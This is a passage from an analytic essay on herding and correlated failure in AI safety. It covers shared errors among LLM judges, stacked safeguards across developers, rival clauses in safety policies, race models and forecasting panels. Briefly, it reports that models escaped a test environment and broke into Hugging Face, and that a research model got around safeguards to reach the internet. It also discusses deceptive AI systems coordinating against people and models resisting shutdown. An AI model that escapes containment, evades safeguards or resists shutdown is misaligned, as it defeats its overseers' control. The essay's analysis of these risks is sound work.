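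Using the best available models does not remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. A panel of $n$ judges carries about as much information as

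$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, so these three counted as about 1.4. On answers from a safety dataset, the three were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

Weaker models can add some independence to a panel of judges because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five of them to a panel of six leading models, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5% on the general test and from 67% to 71% on the safety dataset. However, GPT, Claude and Grok alone scored 93% on the general test, so a more independent panel is not always more accurate.

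Adding models of similar quality helps little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones, with almost no gain beyond five judges. None of these experiments involved a model that was trying to deceive its checker. Such deception might make shared errors more common.

### Four layers and four developers

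Correlated failures are bad among one developer's safety layers, but they can be good across developers. Suppose a developer uses four layers, each with a 10% chance of failing, and a disaster happens only if all four fail. The chance of disaster is $0.1^4$, or 0.01%, if the layers fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

Even a small chance that all the layers fail together can account for most of the risk. If a condition that defeats all four layers at once has a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of disaster is about 1%, a hundred times higher than if the layers failed independently.

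Now suppose there are four developers, each with a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1-0.9^4\approx 34\%.$$

If they all succeed or fail together, it is only 10%. Giving each of the four developers its own four layers combines the two calculations:

| Chance of at least one disaster | Developers fail independently | Developers fail together |
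|---|---|---|
| Each developer's layers fail independently | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Each developer's layers fail together | 34% | 10% |

The safest arrangement is for all developers to use the same set of methods, provided those methods differ greatly from one another. Independence among the methods cuts the risk by a factor of almost a thousand, while similarity among developers cuts it by a factor of four at most.

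It may be hard for developers to use the same methods and still have independent layers of protection, because fewer people will develop unusual methods if every developer copies the same leader. When the risks are small, four developers that fail independently are about four times as likely to have at least one failure as four that fail together. Variety among developers would therefore have to reduce each one's risk by more than about three quarters to be worthwhile.

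### Whether it is lucky that developers are alike

Some people on AI safety forums argue that it is lucky that developers build AI in much the same way, training similar neural networks on similar internet text to make similar chatbots. If four developers all take the same approach, humanity dies out only if that approach is dangerous enough, but if they take four different approaches, any of the four could be enough. On this view, a developer with unusual research is especially worrying even if it is behind, and secrecy adds to the danger by leading developers in different directions.

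The calculation supports this argument when one disaster would be as bad as four, as with extinction, but supports it less when people could recover. The expected number of disasters is 0.4 whether or not the developers are alike, but if they are alike, all four disasters happen together. A government could respond to one failed system with help from the other three developers, but not if all four have the same flaw.

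Another part of the forum argument, which could matter even more, is that similarity leaves safety researchers with only one kind of system to study. Suppose 100 researchers working on one design have an 80% chance of finding and fixing the flaw that would cause a disaster. That would reduce a 10% risk to 2%. If they split up equally among four designs, and each researcher has the same independent chance of success, each group of 25 has only a 33% chance. Each design then has a remaining risk of 6.7%, and the chance of at least one disaster is 24%. With safety research included, the risk is therefore about twelve times as high with four designs as with one, compared with about three times as high without it.

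Similar developers give safety researchers a single target, which is most valuable when the researchers study it in many different ways. If 100 researchers use the same tools and have the same blind spots, most of them add little. Herding among safety researchers would therefore waste much of this advantage.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that if AI systems are alike, the first advanced one has to be safe, because later ones will probably share its flaws. If these systems were deceptive and had similar goals, they could also wait and act against people at the same time, so there might be no smaller failure beforehand to warn people.

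Critics in the discussion of Hubinger's post reply that developers might use the same algorithms but train their systems on different data for different tasks, and that safety may depend on that later training. They add that researchers could catch a deceptive model in the laboratory. Hubinger agrees that similarity between systems would not make catching one less likely, but thinks that studying a reactor meltdown in a laboratory is different from having Chernobyl as an example. Such a discovery would be more useful if systems were similar, because it would apply to all of them.

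### Keeping an alternative in reserve

The forum argument is weakest after someone finds a serious flaw in the design everybody uses. Developers with no alternative must either stop or keep using a system they know is unsafe, and competition makes stopping expensive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared design has a fatal flaw, and researchers would find half of such flaws in time. The risk would stay at 10% if developers carried on anyway, but would fall to 5% if they could switch to a safe alternative.

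Dung and Mai suggest keeping some safety methods in reserve. For example, if models began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a form of training that makes resistance less likely. Developers can have such alternatives without all releasing different systems. An alternative that stays in the laboratory adds much less risk than another system in public use, so the world could keep most of the benefit of having similar developers.

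A reserve method has to be tested on large models before developers need it. Private companies may refuse to pay for costly approaches such as Scientist AI for fear of falling behind, so Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop them. Such projects are more realistic now that governments fund safety research on a large scale than they were when the field relied mainly on one philanthropic organisation.

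A safety method that is ready to use still helps only if developers adopt it. Hubinger expects many organisations to keep copying what others have done even after someone has shown that it is unsafe.

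## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Frontier developers have published policies on when they will use costly safety measures, and some of their promises depend on what other developers do. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish similar policies.

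In October 2024 Anthropic said it wanted to offer an example that others might draw on when writing their own policies. Such imitation need not be herding, because a company may read a rival's reasoning and find it convincing. The law has since given companies another reason to adopt similar policies. GovAI reports that these policies became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

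### What each company may do if a rival is less careful

All three companies have left themselves room to do less if others do less, but they attach different conditions.

| Company and version | If a rival has weaker safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | It may fall short of its recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | If comparisons with rivals play a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report |
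| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "We may adjust our requirements" | It must confirm what the rival did, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, version 2, February 2025 | Its use of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | None specific to this case |

Google DeepMind published a third version of its policy in September 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it rated its Astra model as having critical cybersecurity capability, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

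Anthropic adopted its wording in a February 2026 rewrite. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An Anthropic employee argued in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the change was smaller than it looked, because earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones.

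The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that making safety commitments conditional on what rivals do weakens everyone's promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

Anthropic has also made stricter promises for when its rivals are behind or careful. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will at least match their protections, delaying if necessary.

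Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. One such competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. This could soon matter, because "highly capable" refers to a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold based on the models it expects to build, though it did not think its newest released model had met it (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic can still pause whenever it chooses, but it has not said that it will when neither promise applies.

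### A race between speed and safety

A developer can have good reason to match a less careful rival without believing anything false. In a hypothetical example, two companies can each be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, they are equally likely to be first to build a transformative system. If only one is fast, it has an 80% chance of being first. A careful company's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fast company's has a 15% chance. The company that is first earns 100 if its system is safe, and each company loses 100 if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it.

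| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful company expects | 42.5 | 6 |
| A fast company expects | 55 | 27.5 |

Once its rival is fast, a careful company can raise its expected payoff from 6 to 27.5 by speeding up. Both companies end up fast, so the risk of catastrophe is 15% instead of 5%, and each company's expected payoff is 15 lower than if both had been careful. Both know all the probabilities and agree on them. As in the BIS model of data-centre spending, each company is responding to how its rival's choice affects its own payoff.

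Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a richer version with many firms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes its system less likely to cause a catastrophe but slows the firm down.

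Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. A firm benefits from its safety spending only if it finishes first. Its chance of doing so falls from one in two with two equal firms to one in ten with ten, so it has less reason to spend on safety.

If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there. Suppose $n$ equal firms are racing, $p$ is the chance that the first system causes a catastrophe, a safe success is worth $V$ to the winner and a catastrophe costs every firm $D$. If one firm's withdrawal would not change $p$, it gains the following by staying in:

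$$\left(\frac{1-p}{n}V-pD\right)-(-pD)=\frac{(1-p)V}{n}.$$

With four firms, a 60% chance of catastrophe, and $V$ and $D$ both equal to 100, even the winner expects to lose 20. But a firm that stays in expects to lose 50, while one that leaves expects to lose 60, because the others will build AGI anyway. If all four stopped, none would lose anything. The loss from a catastrophe doesn't affect each firm's decision because the firm would suffer it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that rival powers race because they fear coming second, even when both fear the technology.

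The calculation assumes that leaving changes neither the risk nor the timing. Developers and their critics disagree about this. Anthropic thinks a careful company's departure would raise the risk. If three companies' systems each have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a fourth's has a 5% chance, and all four are equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 12.5%. It rises to 15% if the fourth leaves. Critics reply that a strong fourth company also makes the others hurry. If its presence raises each rival's risk from 15% to 18%, the overall risk with all four is about 14.8%, only slightly lower than the 15% without it.

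### Why more resources can help or hurt

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes the winner's system safer if there are few enough firms for AGI to be worth reaching, but more dangerous if there are more firms than that.

This probably happens because faster rivals reduce a firm's influence over when AGI arrives. If AGI is worth having, a firm spends on speed partly to bring the benefits forward. When better-funded rivals will do that anyway, it can put more into safety. If AGI is expected to do more harm than good, the main reason to go slowly is to postpone it. Well-funded rivals make postponement harder, so the firm may as well try to win.

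Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in a small market and help in a crowded one. Nobody has measured where the effect reverses for real AI companies, and that point depends on how bad they expect a catastrophe to be, so a government cannot use the model to determine which side of it the industry is on. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. But fewer developers might explore fewer safety methods.

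Two other policies in the model change what firms expect of one another. A government could enter the race with its own cautious project, which might win and would encourage private firms to take more care. Or one firm could credibly promise to spend more on safety and go more slowly, which should lead its competitors to slow down too.

That second result is a problem for policies with rival clauses, because a promise that lapses when a rival speeds up gives the rival less reason to slow down. In the two-company example, however, the rival does better by being fast whatever the first company promises, so an unconditional promise to be careful would cut the first company's payoff to 6. Whether a developer should bind itself therefore depends on how strongly its rivals would respond, and theory alone is not enough to determine that.

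Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay release to learn from one another's experiments at no cost to themselves. But they also find that premature release becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike, and AI developers' technologies have become more alike.

### How one company's relaxation could spread

Suppose four developers rate their safeguards from 0 to 100. Three are at 80, and the fourth drops to 40. If the other three have policies that let them relax their safeguards as long as they stay at least 10 points above the weakest developer, they can all drop to 50 without breaking those policies. They would also still meet OpenAI's condition of staying more protective than the rival.

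The decline stops if the weakest developer stays at 40, because the others are not permitted to go below 50. But the weakest may have chosen 40 to gain speed over its rivals, and it loses most of that advantage when they follow. If it cuts its safeguards to 30 to regain it, the others may go to 40. OpenAI's requirement that overall risk must not rise meaningfully could stop this decline, but each step may look small, especially when rivals have already raised the risk.

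A mistake could also start a round of relaxation. If each of the four developers has a 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that a rival has weakened its safeguards, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will make this mistake within a year, and 64% within five years. That developer would then relax its own safeguards, and the others would be right to conclude that a rival had relaxed.

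Herding could also weaken safeguards if a developer treated a rival's weaker safeguards as evidence that the danger was smaller than it had thought. Researchers could distinguish this from a response to competition by looking at how developers react when a rival drops a safeguard by accident. An accident is not evidence about the danger, so developers who relax their own safeguards in response are probably worried about falling behind.

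The same clauses can also deter companies from relaxing their safety policies if rivals can quickly see when they do. In the two-company example, suppose both promise to be careful until they see the other speed up, and payoffs build up evenly over the race. A company that secretly speeds up earns at a rate of 55 until its rival notices, and 27.5 afterwards. Cheating earns more than the 42.5 from keeping the promise only if it stays hidden for more than about 55% of the race. In a year-long race, an inspector who exposed it within six months would remove the incentive to cheat.

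### What inspectors would have to see

Developers do not have this kind of information yet. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that in many cases it will not know enough about competitors to tell whether its commitments apply. Product launches are public, but a company can train a model and use it for its own research months before releasing anything. Inspectors would therefore need to know when large training runs start, which models staff use internally, and what protections are in place at each stage.

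They would also need a way to compare protections. Anthropic no longer lists the exact controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, but acknowledges that they may differ greatly on what makes an argument good. OpenAI is moving in the same direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. An argument can suit an unusual method better than a checklist can, but outsiders will find it harder to tell which developer's protections are weaker.

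In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose using inspections to spread caution instead. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. They resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. In one version, all the developers hire the same auditor, which could tell them about a danger without revealing one company's secrets to another. Under this scheme, a false alarm would do less harm to safety because it would cause an unnecessary pause rather than weaker safeguards. However, companies that expected many false alarms might refuse to join.

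*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each race or pause, where the danger grows as the most capable system moves further ahead of what safety methods can handle. The firms can sustain a joint pause while this gap is small, but they race once it passes a certain size. Even if safety research improves safety almost as fast as capability can grow, both firms could still race all the time. On this account, developers should agree early on how to pause, before a dangerous gap opens.

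### Pauses that rivals did not match

OpenAI paused training in 2026, which is evidence that developers do not always keep pace with one another. In July, its models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

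OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model got around its safeguards and gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, had said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

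OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Google released four in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. OpenAI could have cited this competition as a reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it waited until mid-November and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

These decisions slowed OpenAI, but perhaps not by much. The September pause lasted 11 days, and shelving the model left a gap of about six weeks. After two security failures, the company also had commercial reasons to stop, since another could have driven away customers or brought in regulators. The new safeguards are a more lasting burden. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, which a less careful rival could use for research.

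Anthropic then slowed down without having had an incident of its own. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors did not obviously punish the delay, though one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

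The two companies' delays do not show that restraint spreads from one developer to another, because both companies had seen the same incidents and rapid progress and could have reached similar views independently. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards on the same day as Amodei's announcement. The delays also do not test the rival clauses, because neither company was deciding whether to weaken a safeguard after a rival had done so.

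Amodei does think that good practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterwards. If recruits are honest, the companies are responding to competition for staff, and that competition is improving safety. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, giving other companies a false idea of how much recruits care about it. That could produce a cascade towards a safety practice, and the cascade's value would depend on whether the practice worked.

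### Common standards under the White House accord

Rules that apply to everyone would reduce the need for rival clauses. In the University of Chicago article, Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. This self-interest could explain why Amodei wants a federal law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using each new model to build the next.

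For now, the main shared standards in the United States are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

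The effect of these standards on safety depends on where the government and companies set them, and on how the more careful companies respond. If four developers' safeguards score 40, 60, 80 and 90, a minimum of 60 raises the average from 67.5 to 72.5, provided the other three don't change. But if the two most careful companies decide that 60 is good enough and drop to it, the average falls to 60. Concern for their reputations could lead them to do this, since an executive whose company met the official standard can point to that after an accident.

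The standards will probably make auditing more uniform. If auditors measure the same things in the same way, a company can tell whether a rival has really weakened its safeguards, and will be less likely to relax its own by mistake. But developers tend to improve what auditors measure, so if the standards prescribe particular tests or controls, all six companies could come to rely on methods that fail in the same ways. The accord could avoid much of this problem by setting common rules for what companies must report and how much risk they may leave, while letting them choose different methods and auditors.

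The accord will therefore most likely raise the minimum somewhat among the six and make their safety practices more similar. The balance between these effects depends on how far the January standards prescribe methods. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that falls behind has few reasons to stay in it beyond its reputation and the government's goodwill. The accord also leaves out Chinese developers, whose best models are only some months behind, so a company that wanted to invoke its rival clause could still point to one of them.

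## Forecasts of AI progress and risk

How strict safety rules need to be depends partly on how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Governments and developers often turn to panels of forecasters to estimate this. If the members of a panel herd, everyone who plans around their average forecast may be unprepared for the same events.

Forecasters who move their estimates towards other people's are not always herding. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance and then learns that twenty well-informed people give it 40% should usually raise her estimate.

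### Two panels and what their members see

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The participants were 80 experts on AI and other dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with some of the best records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, first within their own group and later in mixed teams, and could revise their answers. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some questions would take decades to settle, so it also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts.

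The superforecasters and AI experts had plenty of opportunity to herd, yet the two groups' final forecasts were far apart. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Neither group deferred to the other, though people may still have copied members of their own group.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has run roughly monthly surveys since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three, which were answered by 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. They receive about $167 per survey, and the institute offers further prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations.

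Members taking LEAP's survey see background facts, past data and the rules for settling each question. They can compare their answers with other people's only after the institute publishes the results, so their first answers should be fairly independent, although members may know one another and read the same commentary. Later answers are less independent. For example, one question in the second survey listed weaknesses of AI that members had named in the first.

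### Which rules encourage copying

LEAP scores yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 30% chance, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 30% and 0.25 if she says 10% to match the crowd.

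Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts, as in economists' models of forecasting contests.

Other scoring systems reward copying. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, studied websites that score people relative to other forecasters. Suppose $n$ people give the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, with average $\bar p$, and the outcome $o$ is 1 or 0. Someone who copies the average beats the others' average score by

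$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(p_i-o)^2-(\bar p-o)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the outcome and is never negative, so copying is always at least as good as leaving the question blank, even for someone who knows nothing about it. If three people forecast 10%, 20% and 60%, someone who copies their mean forecast of 30% beats their average score by 0.047 whatever the outcome. Copying gains the most when the others disagree most, which is also when another independent opinion would be most useful.

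Copied forecasts also make a group's average slower to reflect new information. If thirty people copy an average of 20% and then forget about the question, while ten others learn something new and move to 40%, the average rises only to 25%. Sempere and Lawsen add that forecasters who compete with one another have a reason to withhold evidence. But Sempere and Lawsen see little harm in newcomers starting from the group's forecast and adjusting it slightly, since these adjustments may improve it.

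Panels have a further problem with questions that no outside data can settle. LEAP's first survey asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, describe AI progress since the survey as slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, but this doesn't mean the panel saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also answer 23%. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discussed the error of treating the two figures as the same, and the institute revised its report.

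Asking panel members to predict the panel's 2030 verdict rewards them for predicting their colleagues' opinions, so a member with an unusual view has a reason not to report it. This pull towards the consensus is weaker than it seems, because members will have seen how AI turned out by the time they give that verdict.

### How far the experts disagree

Murphy and colleagues attributed about 49% of the variation in the experts' forecasts to individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers, and 51% to differences between experts. If everyone had copied the same person, the second share would be close to zero.

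A simple model gives a better benchmark. Suppose all experts start from the same public evidence, and each then receives an independent private signal. If an honest expert puts a weight of $w$ on her signal and $1-w$ on the public evidence, disagreement makes up

$$\frac{w}{1+w}$$

of the total variation. When the signal and the public evidence are equally reliable, $w$ is one half and disagreement accounts for a third of the variation. It can never exceed half, however good the signals are. LEAP's 51% is therefore slightly more than this model allows, so the experts probably start from different views of how technology develops, or are too confident in their own.

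This is evidence against a single herd, but it does not rule out several. If half the panel copied a famous optimist and the other half a famous pessimist, the experts would disagree widely while contributing little independent evidence. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, so if such camps exist, they are not divided by profession. Ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with AI risk, were twice as common among respondents as among the people invited (28% and 14%). Correcting for this overrepresentation barely changed the results.

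Experts and superforecasters can have similar median forecasts even when individuals disagree. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a commercial AI system that can outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

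These dates assume that it happens before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, or about 20% overall. A government that planned only for 2050 would be ignoring the chance of it happening at least eleven years earlier.

The spring survey also repeated a question from 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 of the century and 9 of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

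Herding could explain this convergence, because the institute had published the first results in the meantime. But both groups also saw nine months of rapid AI progress, which gave the people with lower estimates more reason to change their minds. The experts' average rose too, which superforecasters copying the experts would not alone explain. The institute could separate these explanations by showing the earlier results to a random half of the panel before it repeats a question. If that half moved closer together than the other half, seeing the results would be the cause.

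### When everyone is wrong in the same direction

Forecasters in both projects have often underestimated AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. On the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not just assuming that technology changes slowly.

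| Question | Date of forecast | Experts' forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | 8.6% chance | Reached in July 2025 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 | August–September 2025 | 10% chance | Solutions in September and November 2026 |
| Best score on a hard programming test in 2026 | November–December 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
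| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030. But the test had only 15 problems at the time, so the difference between 14% and 33% was about three problems.

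All four misses could be explained by AI improving faster than most people expected, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Forecasters who had never heard of one another would still have made similar mistakes if they had all underestimated the general pace of progress.

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems shows how hard it is to detect herding from a shared mistake. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these seven problems, only one of which had been solved when LEAP asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

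About a year later, on 8 September 2026, an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Computers have checked both proofs.

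For the 2027 date, the middle half of the experts gave chances between 3% and 20%, a spread of 17 percentage points. The event happened, so the median forecast was wrong by 90 points, about five times the spread. Guedj and Bouchaud treated ratios of this size as evidence that financial analysts were copying one another.

That conclusion would be even less safe here than it was for company earnings. Suppose a panel gives a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and ten of them happen. The panel is perfectly calibrated, but it misses by 90 points on ten questions and by 10 points on the others, so its typical (root-mean-square) error is 30 points. Its members could all have reached 10% independently. The outcome of a single yes-or-no question is therefore almost no evidence about herding, though it does favour the experts who gave the event a higher chance. A tenth of all the experts gave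 it at least 44.5%.

A good explanation for the low forecasts is that the experts relied on much of the same public evidence, which appears in their written reasons, as summarised by Murphy and colleagues. Optimists cited AI's Olympiad results and a remark by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Pessimists replied that these problems can take up a whole career, and that only one had been solved in 25 years. None of the experts could have tested the internal model that OpenAI used a year later.

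Some experts also gave low forecasts because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. LEAP's question settles as "no" unless the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that someone has found a solution. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the Riemann announcement as having "enormous historic significance" but defends the institute's unhurried evaluation. If LEAP waits for that evaluation to finish, the 2027 question could formally settle as "no". An expert who expected this could have given a low probability without underestimating AI.

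### What the overshoot test would need

The overshoot test would be more informative about herding than the spread of forecasts. It detects herding among financial analysts by checking how often their forecasts land on the far side of the outcome from the consensus. No well-known study has run it on forecasts of AI progress. The test needs data on many questions, including each person's forecast, the consensus they could see when they made it, and the outcome.

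For yes-or-no questions the test needs a small change, because any probability between 0 and 1 lies between the two possible outcomes. Let $F$ be the forecast, $C$ the earlier consensus and $E$ the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Researchers could estimate $a$ and $b$ in

$$E-C=a+b(F-C)+\text{error}.$$

Honest forecasts should give a $b$ of about 1. Suppose the consensus is 20% on many unrelated questions, and some forecasters say 30%. If they are honest, about 30% of the events should happen. If 40% happen, $b$ is 2, and the forecasters were herding, because they moved only half as far from the consensus as their information justified. If 25% happen, $b$ is one half, and they were exaggerating. A general surprise, such as faster progress in every area, would mainly change $a$.

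LEAP could eventually supply much of this data, because it plans to repeat some questions every year. The previous year's published median could serve as the consensus. But the first question it repeated, about AI's effect on society, can't be used because the institute considers it too subjective to settle. Forecasting websites that record every change to a forecast, such as Metaculus, already have more suitable data.

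Researchers would also need questions about very different subjects. A thousand forecasts of one test score add little more information about the outcome than a single forecast, and the answers to questions about several AI tests may all depend on the same advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of one year of forecasts. Scoring such forecasts shows who was accurate, but researchers would also have to know what consensus each person had seen to find out whether people herded.

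### Company leaders who stand apart

Leaders of AI companies have made much bolder forecasts than the panels. Murphy and colleagues quote several. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected general AI during Donald Trump's second term. That August, Hassabis expected it in perhaps five to ten years.

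Leaders of AI companies may gain from departing from the consensus. A forecast that AI will soon transform the economy can attract investors and staff, and chief executives are not fined for inaccurate forecasts. This gives them a reason to exaggerate. But they also see models before the public does, so their honest forecasts could also be bolder than the consensus.

AI company leaders' forecasts have so far been more accurate than their incentives might suggest. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

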